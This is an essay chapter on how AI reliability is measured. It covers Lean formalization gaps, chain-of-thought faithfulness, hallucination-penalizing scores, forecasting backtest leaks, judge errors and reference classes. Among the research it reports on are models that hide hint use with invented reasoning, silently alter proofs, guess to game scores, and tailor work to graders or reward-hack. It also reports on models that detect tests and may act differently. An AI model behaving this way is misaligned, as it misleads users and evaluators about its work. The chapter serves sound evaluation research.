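Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so $0^3+0^3=0^3$ is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement.

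Translation mistakes are more dangerous when they make a theorem easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) considers the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, which means that there is one point where the function is at least as high as at every other. If a translator reverses the order of "there is" and "every", the statement says only that for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because every point can be paired with itself. Systems that automatically translate mathematics into Lean accept the reversed version as a valid output.

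Such a mistake was fairly easy to rule out for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in a trusted library. Other theorems need many new definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and understanding what it proves requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. It considers the best evidence that the statement is right to be that Axiom's system managed to prove it. That is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but it is much weaker than a proof.

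Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem in about 38 of 290 cases. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code might easily assume so.

Even when the theorem is the right one, the written argument for it may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The proof factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but the correct factors are $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The chatbot used the correct ones without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The researchers also found mismatches between OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations,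 which describe the motion of fluids, and its accompanying Lean code. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the corresponding one in the code. They conclude that the Lean code confirms the theorem, but mathematicians still have to check the paper's argument in the usual way. They don't say that the paper is wrong.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model's chain of thought can likewise differ from the process that produced its answer. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires that the steps in faithful reasoning affect the answer. If we replace a step with its negation and the answer stays the same, that step was irrelevant.

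Another test is to put a hint in the question and see whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports that models often invent a derivation that leads to the hinted answer. It also describes the opposite problem, in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps and corrects it without changing the text.

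A model that has a hint doesn't need to reason, so these results don't mean that written reasoning is usually for show. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2025 which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. Similarly, a student who copies an answer from a neighbor might make up an explanation afterward, but would use the intermediate results when multiplying two long numbers on paper. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so even a useful chain of thought may end with steps that didn't affect the answer.

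An evaluator who counts right answers doesn't need the model's stated reasoning to reflect how it reached them. But if the wording of many test questions reveals the answer, a model that scores 90% may do much worse on questions without such clues. Reading its reasoning may not expose the problem, because the steps can look plausible and never mention the clues.

The value of the step test depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A valid proof settles whether a theorem is true, no matter how the model found it. The Riemann hypothesis would be just as certain if Claude had written the proof's 17 million lines by accident. But a model's written steps are evidence of how well it reasons only to the extent that they are faithful to its actual reasoning. Goldman's Nelson, who believed a mathematical truth because of confused reasoning, could have copied out a correct proof from a textbook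 afterward. On Goldman's theory, his belief would still be unjustified if the proof had no effect on it.

### Questions without proofs

Outside mathematics, even good arguments contain few deductive steps. Suppose a city council asks a model whether closing a shopping street to cars would help the shops. The model replies that shops in two similar towns gained customers after those towns closed a street, so shops here probably would too. The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, because the towns may differ in some way that matters. A strict test of validity would reject this argument, along with nearly every good argument about history, medicine or politics.

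We could make the argument valid by adding the premise that whatever happened in those towns will happen here. Ben's argument about the wet street is Anna's with a stronger premise of this kind. But this only moves the doubt from the last step to the new premise. We can make any argument valid this way, so the council learns almost nothing from an argument's validity.

A grader can still check whether the shops in the other towns gained customers, and whether the model contradicts itself. The probability axioms also limit how confident the model should be. If it puts the chance that the closures caused the gains at 70%, and the chance that the same would happen here if they did at 60%, it should put the chance that both are true at only 42%. But the council can't use the axioms to check whether the 70% and 60%, the figures that matter most, are sensible.

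Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback for most others. That would favor grading the steps of the model's advice, since it may be years before anyone knows what happened to the shops. But graders probably couldn't do this consistently. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed on the first wrong step in a physics solution only 43% of the time, and a wrong equation is a much clearer mistake than a weak comparison between towns.

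Even if the graders agreed, they might all prefer arguments that merely sound convincing. To find out, an evaluator would have to collect the model's arguments about questions that events have since settled and check whether the conclusions the graders approved were true more often than the ones they rejected.

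## Scoring AI beliefs against the facts

To measure how often a model is right, an evaluator chooses questions, collects the model's answers, establishes the correct answers and calculates a score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does this for factual knowledge.

1. A program writes short questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. It drops questions that are ambiguous or too easy for current models. The first version of the test had 6,000 questions.
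2. Each model answers from memory, without access to the web. The instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.
3. The source behind each question supplies the correct answer.
4. Another language model compares the two. If the correct answer is 24.8, the grader should mark "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as no answer.
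5. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can range from −100 to 100.

This test measures a model's confidence only by whether it answers. An evaluator can learn more by asking for a percentage with each answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, says it is 90% sure each time, and gets 70 right. The squared gap is 0.01 for each right answer and 0.81 for each wrong one, so the Brier score is

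$$0.7\times0.01+0.3\times0.81=0.25$$

The model would have scored the same by saying 50% every time. If it had said 70%, its score would have been $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. In general, a model that always states confidence $p$ and is right a share $b$ of the time scores

$$B=(p-b)^2+b(1-b)$$

The first term, here 0.04, is the penalty for overconfidence. The second term, here 0.21, remains even when the model is perfectly calibrated. A user who hears "70%" every time still can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. The model could reduce the second term only by distinguishing its better answers from its worse ones, as Ines distinguishes wet days from dry ones by looking at the sky.

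An evaluator who looks only at calibration may prefer the less useful forecaster. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals electing one of themselves pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because one favorite in five wins, which is 20% rather than 10%. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster higher, at 0.0085 to the first's 0.0099. Part of the problem is the small sample, since the share of five favorites who win a single election can only be 0% or 20%, and neither matches a forecast of 10%.

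Brier scores can mislead too, because they depend on how predictable the events are. A forecaster who knows only an event's base rate expects a score of 0.25 if it happens half the time and 0.0475 if it happens 5% of the time. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, someone who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate of the others scores 0.125. Someone who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others scores about 0.10 and ranks higher. If the rare events are major earthquakes, the first forecaster is probably more valuable.

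### When guessing pays

Developers train and select models partly by their test scores, so the scoring rule can affect how models behave. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests encourage models to make things up. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

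If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, guessing like this is the best strategy. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

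$$p-k(1-p)$$

This is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. A penalty of one point, as large as the reward for a right answer, makes guessing worthwhile only above 50%. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raise it to 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 as the penalty for a 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

They recommend stating the threshold in each question and adding such penalties to the main tests that developers compete on. A model can adjust its caution to the penalty only if the question specifies it. An evaluator can then check whether the model makes fewer mistakes as the threshold rises.

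Scoring is one cause of false answers, and learning to predict text is another. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict text will make errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of how often the model will be asked about one it hasn't seen. The result assumes that the model is roughly calibrated as a predictor of text. A model could avoid all errors by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict text badly.

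The argument about incentives explains why further training might not remove these errors, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from test scores. Developers also reward models for pleasing users, who may prefer a confident answer to an honest refusal.

Even a proper scoring rule can encourage bad forecasts if only the top scorer wins. Suppose a test has many questions about government policy, each with a 2/3 chance of "yes" if one party wins the next election and a 1/3 chance if the other does. If the election is a toss-up, the honest forecast is 50% for every question, which scores 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who assumes the first party will win and answers 2/3 throughout can expect to score about 0.22 if it does and 0.33 if it doesn't. That is worse on average, but if some rivals assume one party will win and others assume the other will, one of them will probably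 beat the honest forecaster whoever wins.

Paleka and colleagues use coin flips to illustrate how a forecaster can top a ranking through luck. They also quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted structuring the answers to win rather than to be as accurate as possible. They don't know whether language models do the same. They propose testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one lucky bet can't decide the ranking.

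### How often leading models guess

When Jackson and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, a figure Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate".

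By the autumn of 2026, the best models could recall many more facts, but many still guessed often. On an updated version of the test, the rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models. The results for two Google models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and those for Claude Fable 5.2 come from the company's current leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some figures in this table are calculated from the published ones, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

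| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | Right, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 96% |

The 59% rate belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 50% on the same version of the test. On the older version, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's previous flagship to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest increase in right answers. So a developer can greatly reduce guessing without teaching a model many new facts, but the improvement may not last.

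If we treat answers as beliefs, the last column is Goldman's success rate, the share of a process's beliefs that are true. By that measure Gemini 4 Argon is the most reliable of the four, because it declines to answer about half the questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest test score, 67 to Argon's 46, because it gives more correct answers and loses only one point for each mistake. If each mistake lost nine points, Fable's score would be −29 and Argon's about 30. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have answered fewer questions if its instructions had mentioned a larger penalty. Still, which model is best depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

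A high hallucination rate doesn't prove a model is overconfident. Suppose a model is 70% sure of its answer to every question, and is right 70% of the time. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it should answer everything, and would score $70-30=40$. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate would be 100%, because it would answer every question it got wrong. A model that never answers has a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

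The leaderboard offers little evidence that models get better at recognizing what they don't know when they reason for longer. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% with a medium amount of reasoning and 11% with a high amount. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77%, 78% and 79% of questions correctly at its three highest reasoning settings, while its rate stayed between about 56% and 59%. Each comparison involves a single model, so differences in training can't explain the results, but two models are too few to show what longer reasoning does in general.

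The kind of training probably matters more. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterward. Damani and colleagues avoided this effect by rewarding a reasoning model for accurate confidence as well as right answers.

Artificial Analysis has since done something close to what Kalai and colleagues recommended. Its main index of model ability now includes this test, with a weight of 10% for right answers and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Developers who want to rank high on the index now have some reason to discourage their models from guessing.

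### Testing forecasts on the past

The best way to test an AI system's forecasts is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes, but this can take years. Researchers therefore often use backtests, in which they choose a past date, try to limit the model to what people knew then, and ask about later events whose outcomes are already known. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways information about the future can leak into such a test.

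The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. One set, limited to questions settled by January 2024, included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer could not be settled as "no" before 2036, so the question's inclusion shows that the answer is "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this flaw, as did at least 10% of those in another.

The flaw is especially serious for forecasts about the next decade, because a recent backtest can include only questions that were resolved early. Paleka and colleagues advise using a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed the answer by now, whichever answer turned out to be correct. This rule is sound, but it excludes almost every recent long-range question.

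A related problem is that questions written from news reports can give away their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One data set asks whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had happened. To measure the effect, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions from the same data set and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news about the events. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers wrote new questions by the same method, using better models and instructions, it still got 55% right.

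Search engines also leak information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo and limited the results to January through September 2024, one result mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, probably because the search engine learned to connect the two after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Using a saved copy of the web, as FutureSearch does, can keep later changes to pages from reaching the model, but it can't stop the model from remembering what happened.

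*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies this last problem in economic forecasting. A model may seem to infer from a 2021 US Federal Reserve statement that inflation is about to rise, when its training data already included reports of the inflation that followed. Researchers can test for this by giving the model a date without the statement and asking about an outcome that appears only in later text. They can also compare versions of a model whose training stopped at different times. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that restricting the information in a backtest doesn't eliminate this risk, because the model may already have learned the outcome in training.

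Developers usually announce a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but these dates are not always exact. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between President Biden and President Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it described their meeting on November 15. This may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit.

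Asking only about events after the model's release is safer, but new models replace old ones quickly, so most of these questions cover only a few months. Success at short-range forecasts may not carry over to longer ones.

A model can also get a good score by copying human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. A model that has read those prices can match human forecasters without any forecasting ability. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market price and measuring how much the model's forecast improves on it.

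They acknowledge they haven't shown that any of these leaks inflated a published result. A leak that helps every model equally would leave the ranking unchanged, but it would still make the scores too high. Claims that models forecast as well as people do are based on those scores.

Evaluators have no quick way to score today's models on ten-year forecasts. A researcher could train a model only on text from before 2015 and ask it about 2025, but the result would measure that model, not the ones people use now. In the meantime, evaluators can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. Artificial Analysis similarly tests whether a model makes the same choice when the order or wording of the options changes.

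### Judges in place of facts

Some questions will never have an outcome that settles them. For example, people with the same figures still disagree about whether particular tax cuts helped the economy. To score a model on such questions, an evaluator needs a person or another model to decide which answers count as right.

Judges make mistakes even on questions with clear answers. In their earlier study of consistency, Paleka and colleagues used an AI search tool to find out what had happened, and the tool was wrong about 1% to 5% of the time. Polymarket, a betting site that pays out real money, has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) had to revise "ambiguous or erroneous questions" when it updated its knowledge test in October. Kalai and colleagues note that language models grade several popular tests and may sometimes mark a confident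 bluff as correct.

If these mistakes are random, they have little effect on a ranking of models by accuracy. Suppose a judge wrongly reverses 5% of the outcomes on yes-or-no questions. A model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 77% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 9, but the better model still ranks higher.

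Random mistakes do more damage to scores for confidence. Some evaluators use the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the recorded outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 0.1% chance loses heavily if a judge wrongly records that it happened. Paleka and colleagues calculate how a forecaster could protect itself by never going above or below certain limits. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share $\eta$ of the outcomes are wrong, the best lower limit is

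$$t=\frac{2\eta}{1+2\eta}$$

When 5% of outcomes are wrong, the forecaster gets the best score by keeping every forecast between about 9% and 91%. A model trained on such a score could therefore learn to understate well-founded certainty.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because a model can earn a high score by sharing them. Suppose a judge of yes-or-no questions is right 80% of the time, and a model is right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$ of the time. A second model that predicts the judge's answers perfectly agrees with the judge every time but is right only 80% of the time. An evaluator who scores models by their agreement with the judge will conclude that the second model is better. This risk grows as models become more accurate than the people or programs that grade them.

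Some models may already tailor their work to the grader. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is only one user's impression, but there is firmer evidence that graders can reward the wrong thing. For example, model graders gave generous marks to proofs with fatal errors.

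An evaluator can estimate how often a judge errs by testing it on questions with known answers. Jackson and colleagues did a version of this when they tested several language models as graders and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human grading. Agreement with humans is a good check for short factual answers, since a person can easily see whether "25" matches "24.8". It would be much weaker for a question about tax cuts, because human graders who all favored the same answer might have good evidence for it or might share the same politics.

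## Choosing which process and which environment to score

A success rate describes how well a process does in a particular environment, so an evaluator has to choose both before counting right answers. Two evaluators who choose different ones can give a model different scores even if they agree about which of its answers were right.

### One belief, many processes

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, give the example of Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. Only a repeatable type of process has a success rate, and the process behind Smith's belief belongs to many types. She formed the belief by sight and by relying on the shape of a leaf. Because window glass is solid, she also formed it by judging the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are usually bad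 at. Process reliabilism can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified until somebody decides which type counts.

A language model's answers raise the same problem. Suppose a doctor asks a model about the dose of a drug, using a particular prompt and a search tool. An evaluator has records of 10,000 earlier answers from this model, with these invented results:

| Description of the process | Answers on record | Share right |
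|---|---|---|
| This model | 10,000 | 90% |
| This model on medicine | 800 | 80% |
| This model with this prompt and search tool | 2,000 | 95% |
| This model on medicine, with this prompt and search tool | 10 | 90% |

If a process must be right at least 85% of the time to count as reliable, the doctor's answer comes from a reliable process under the first and third descriptions but not the second. The third description fits the case best, but nine right answers out of ten are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The 800 medical answers let us estimate accuracy on medical questions to within about three percentage points.

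Statisticians face a version of this whenever they apply figures about a group to one of its members. They call the group a reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one the reference class problem. *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem* (Buchholz, 2023) reviews the two best-known pieces of advice. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Wesley Salmon added that we should divide a class only by features that make a difference to the outcome. On this advice, the evaluator should separate medical questions from the rest, because the model does worse on them, but shouldn't separate questions by the day of the week, which makes no difference. The advice doesn't settle the doctor's case, however, because medical questions and questions with a search tool overlap, and neither group is contained in the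 other.

An American court faced this problem after officers at a New York airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin in 1991. Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The first estimate was 427.7 grams times eight, but the resulting judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The next estimate used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. It isn't clear why that was the right group, rather than all smugglers at the airport or Nigerian smugglers at every airport, and each group would have given a different total.

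### Replies to the generality problem

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must choose types by a general principle instead of case by case, give plausible verdicts, and avoid bringing in another theory of justification. A reliabilist would break the third condition by sorting all beliefs into those based on adequate evidence and those based on inadequate evidence. The verdicts might be sensible, but they would depend on the evidence rather than on reliability.

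Everyday categories of process, such as "careful looking", overlap, so one belief usually fits several of them. They are also too broad, since a quick glance can tell us that there is a tree in the yard but not how many leaves it has.

William Alston hoped that psychology could better identify the process behind a belief. He proposed that each belief comes from one psychologically real function, which takes certain features of experience as inputs and produces beliefs as outputs. Conee and Feldman reply that a pot of water boiling at sea level can be described as boiling water at sea level, as boiling water, or as a boiling liquid, and all three descriptions are physically real. Similarly, Smith's way of recognizing maples is part of her way of recognizing trees in general.

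Always scoring the most specific type of process gives bad verdicts, though it would spare us this choice. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that the tree is an elm, believing that nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, this exact process never goes wrong, so by the reliability standard Jones is as well justified as a botanist.

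Mark Heller thinks the demand for a general principle is unreasonable. People call things reliable every day without confusion, because the context shows which type of process they mean. Conee and Feldman agree that this sometimes happens. If the owner of an old car has just listed three ways of starting it, we know what "that way is reliable" refers to. But someone who says that Smith knows there is a maple outside usually has no type in mind. A speaker can also have the wrong type in mind, for instance by assuming that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse when she recognized its song.

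Conee and Feldman conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak", but later philosophers have been more hopeful. Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the relevant type is forming a given belief on the basis of the evidence the believer actually used. Jack Lyons proposed that two beliefs come from the same process if the mind followed the same steps with the same settings. But if a doctor believes whatever a model tells her, both proposals seem to treat all the resulting beliefs as products of one process, even if the model is far better on some questions than on others. She has the same kind of evidence each time and handles it in the same way.

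Heller's reply works better for an evaluator than for a philosopher. A hospital choosing between two models needs their success rates on medical questions with its own prompt and tools. A developer deciding whether to add a search tool needs the rates with and without it. The decision determines the relevant type, and the evaluator can state it explicitly, so it doesn't matter that ordinary speakers often have no particular type in mind. But the evaluator still has only ten relevant answers about the doctor's question, and specifying the type doesn't establish whether the doctor's belief is justified.

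### Prediction at scale

Machine learning may reduce the conflict between choosing a narrow class and having enough data. Unlike older methods such as regression, deep neural networks can often use a very large number of details about each case and still predict new cases well. Buchholz argues that such a network sometimes in effect uses a very narrow reference class without running out of data. But two networks that are equally accurate overall can still give the same person very different probabilities.

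Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert argue that this problem becomes less serious when a model makes predictions about many people. In 2023, they and Scott Weinstein published a procedure for reconciling two models that disagree. For example, a hospital might have two models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted within 12 weeks.

1. Collect the patients for whom the two estimates differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 5 percentage points.
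2. Separate the patients to whom the first model gives the higher probability from those to whom the second does, and take the larger group.
3. Compare each model's average estimate for this group with the share of the group that actually returned. The two averages are more than 5 points apart, so at least one of them must be wrong by more than 2.5 points.
4. Shift that model's estimates for the group by the size of its error, and start again.

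If the first model's estimates for the group average 60%, the second model's average 30%, and 35% of the patients returned, the first model's estimates are 25 points too high on average. Lowering them by 25 points reduces the model's average squared error in the group by at least $0.25^2$, or about 0.06. Each correction improves a model's Brier score, and a Brier score can't go below zero, so the procedure has to end. When it does, the two models differ by more than 5 points on at most 5% of patients. For models that start with a Brier score of 0.1 or better, this takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records, ignoring constant factors.

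So a hospital with enough records never has to choose between two equally well-supported models that disagree about a large share of its patients. But the procedure can't settle the right probability for one particular patient, who either returns or doesn't. That patient may be among the 5% on whom the models still disagree. Even when the models agree, both may be as uninformative as Owen, who gives the same forecast every day.

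The same approach could help with the doctor's question. The evaluator has one estimate of 80%, because the question is medical, and another of 95%, because the model has a search tool. Since these estimates conflict, the evaluator knows to collect more of the model's answers to medical questions when it has the search tool. Ten answers are too few to choose between the estimates, but a few hundred more would probably be enough.

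### Whose questions to count

A model's success rate also depends on what people ask it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows a way of handling this from software engineering. An engineer first describes how a particular user will use a program, including how often each kind of request will occur. If $P(x)$ is the share of requests of kind $x$ and $F(x)$ is how often the program fails on them, the user's failure rate is

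$$\sum_x P(x)\,F(x)$$

Suppose a model fails on 2% of requests to draft an email and 20% of questions about taxes. The same model will then fail on 2.9% of requests from someone who asks about taxes 5% of the time and emails the rest, and on 11% of requests from someone who asks about each half the time.

For the same reason, the number of faults in a system is a poor guide to its reliability. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculated that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

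Many AI benchmarks consist of unusually hard questions, which are useful for finding weaknesses. Zhao compares them to a driving lesson that keeps returning to the difficult maneuvers. If 80% of a test's questions are about taxes, the model above will fail on 16.4% of the test, a rate neither user will experience. But an evaluator who knows each user's mix of requests can reweight the results to calculate that user's failure rate. Without that information, the score may still show which of two models is better at hard questions, but not how often either model will fail in use.

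### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, show that no method of forming beliefs is the most reliable in every environment. Roughly, if we give equal weight to every way the unseen cases could turn out, all methods of predicting them are equally accurate on average.

The next three days have eight possible patterns of wet and dry weather. If Owen predicts rain every day, he is right three times in one pattern, twice in three patterns, once in three others, and never in the last, for an average of 1.5 correct days. Ruth, who predicts dry weather every day, has the same average, and so does anyone who uses past weather to make a more careful prediction.

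Despite these theorems, some methods work better than others in practice. In the town where it rains on 80% of days, Owen is right four times as often as Ruth. The theorems average over every possible pattern, and hardly any resemble the town's weather. Of all the possible patterns over 100 days, fewer than one in a billion have 80 or more wet days. Giving every pattern equal weight amounts to assuming that the past is no evidence about the future, so it isn't neutral. The same assumption made it impossible to learn anything from nine green emeralds.

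The theorems show that a method can do better than chance in some environments only if it does worse in others. Anyone who claims that a model is right 90% of the time therefore needs to say on which cases. Coherent reasoners have no advantage under the theorems either. A prior that favors some patterns over others helps where those patterns are common and hurts where they are rare.

### When the cases change

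An evaluator usually measures a model on one set of cases and wants to know how it will do on another. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier on vehicles in unusual poses. The classifier recognized them perfectly in ordinary poses, but it got 97% of all possible poses wrong. It mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow, and it was often highly confident when it was wrong.

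Neither figure is the classifier's true reliability. Almost every bus on an ordinary road is upright, so the score for ordinary poses is a better guide to most journeys. On the normal-conditions view of reliability, the classifier might not even be faulty. But a self-driving car has to recognize overturned buses too.

The environment can also change over time. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, describe a program that has learned to recognize COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, some of those symptoms become less common, and the program gets worse even though no one has changed it. Doctors could anticipate this if they knew which symptoms the program relied on, but they often don't know.

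OpenAI has measured how well tests of language models predict their behavior in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They calculated the rates of various kinds of misbehavior in these replies and compared them with the rates after the model's release. The study covered four releases and about 1.3 million conversations.

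The usual alternative is to test a new model on prompts that caused trouble for earlier ones. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether that frequency would rise or fall in ordinary use 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

The replays were much less accurate for some rates. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in one kind of reward hacking (earning reward in a way its developers did not intend) in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. If the replay had matched the real system perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of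 about 2.5. An accurate replay therefore has to reproduce the tools as well as the users' questions. These figures measure misbehavior, not wrong answers, but a change in a model's tools could also affect its accuracy.

### Models that suspect a test

A test can also be unrepresentative because the model recognizes it as a test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would look safer than it is, just as leaked answers in a forecasting test overstate what a model knows.

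Many models can apparently tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, looking for a pattern of internal activity that distinguished benchmark prompts from real users' messages. Given one prompt of each kind, the best version of this measure ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time for every model. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that the model took the prompt for a test, and the internal measure was almost useless for predicting which responses would. An evaluator who reads only a model's responses could easily miss that it has detected a test.

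It is less clear how much these suspicions affect what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, including controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Two other open models showed a difference in the same direction. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because tasks that look more like tests may also be easier to handle safely. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct response might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so.

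If suspicion caused the whole difference, a test that the model suspected in a fifth of episodes would show an unsafe rate of 36%, compared with 39% in real use. If the model suspected the test every time, the rate would be only 24%. So the error depends heavily on how obvious the test is. Williams and colleagues found that models showed suspicion far less often in replayed conversations than in traditional tests, and about as often as in real use.

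When researchers also inserted remarks about being tested into the reasoning of eight open models, or deleted such remarks, the models' answers changed only slightly. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, likewise reports that detecting a test and behaving differently in one do not always occur together. The evidence so far supports making tests realistic, but not assuming that a model's good behavior in a test is faked.

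### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

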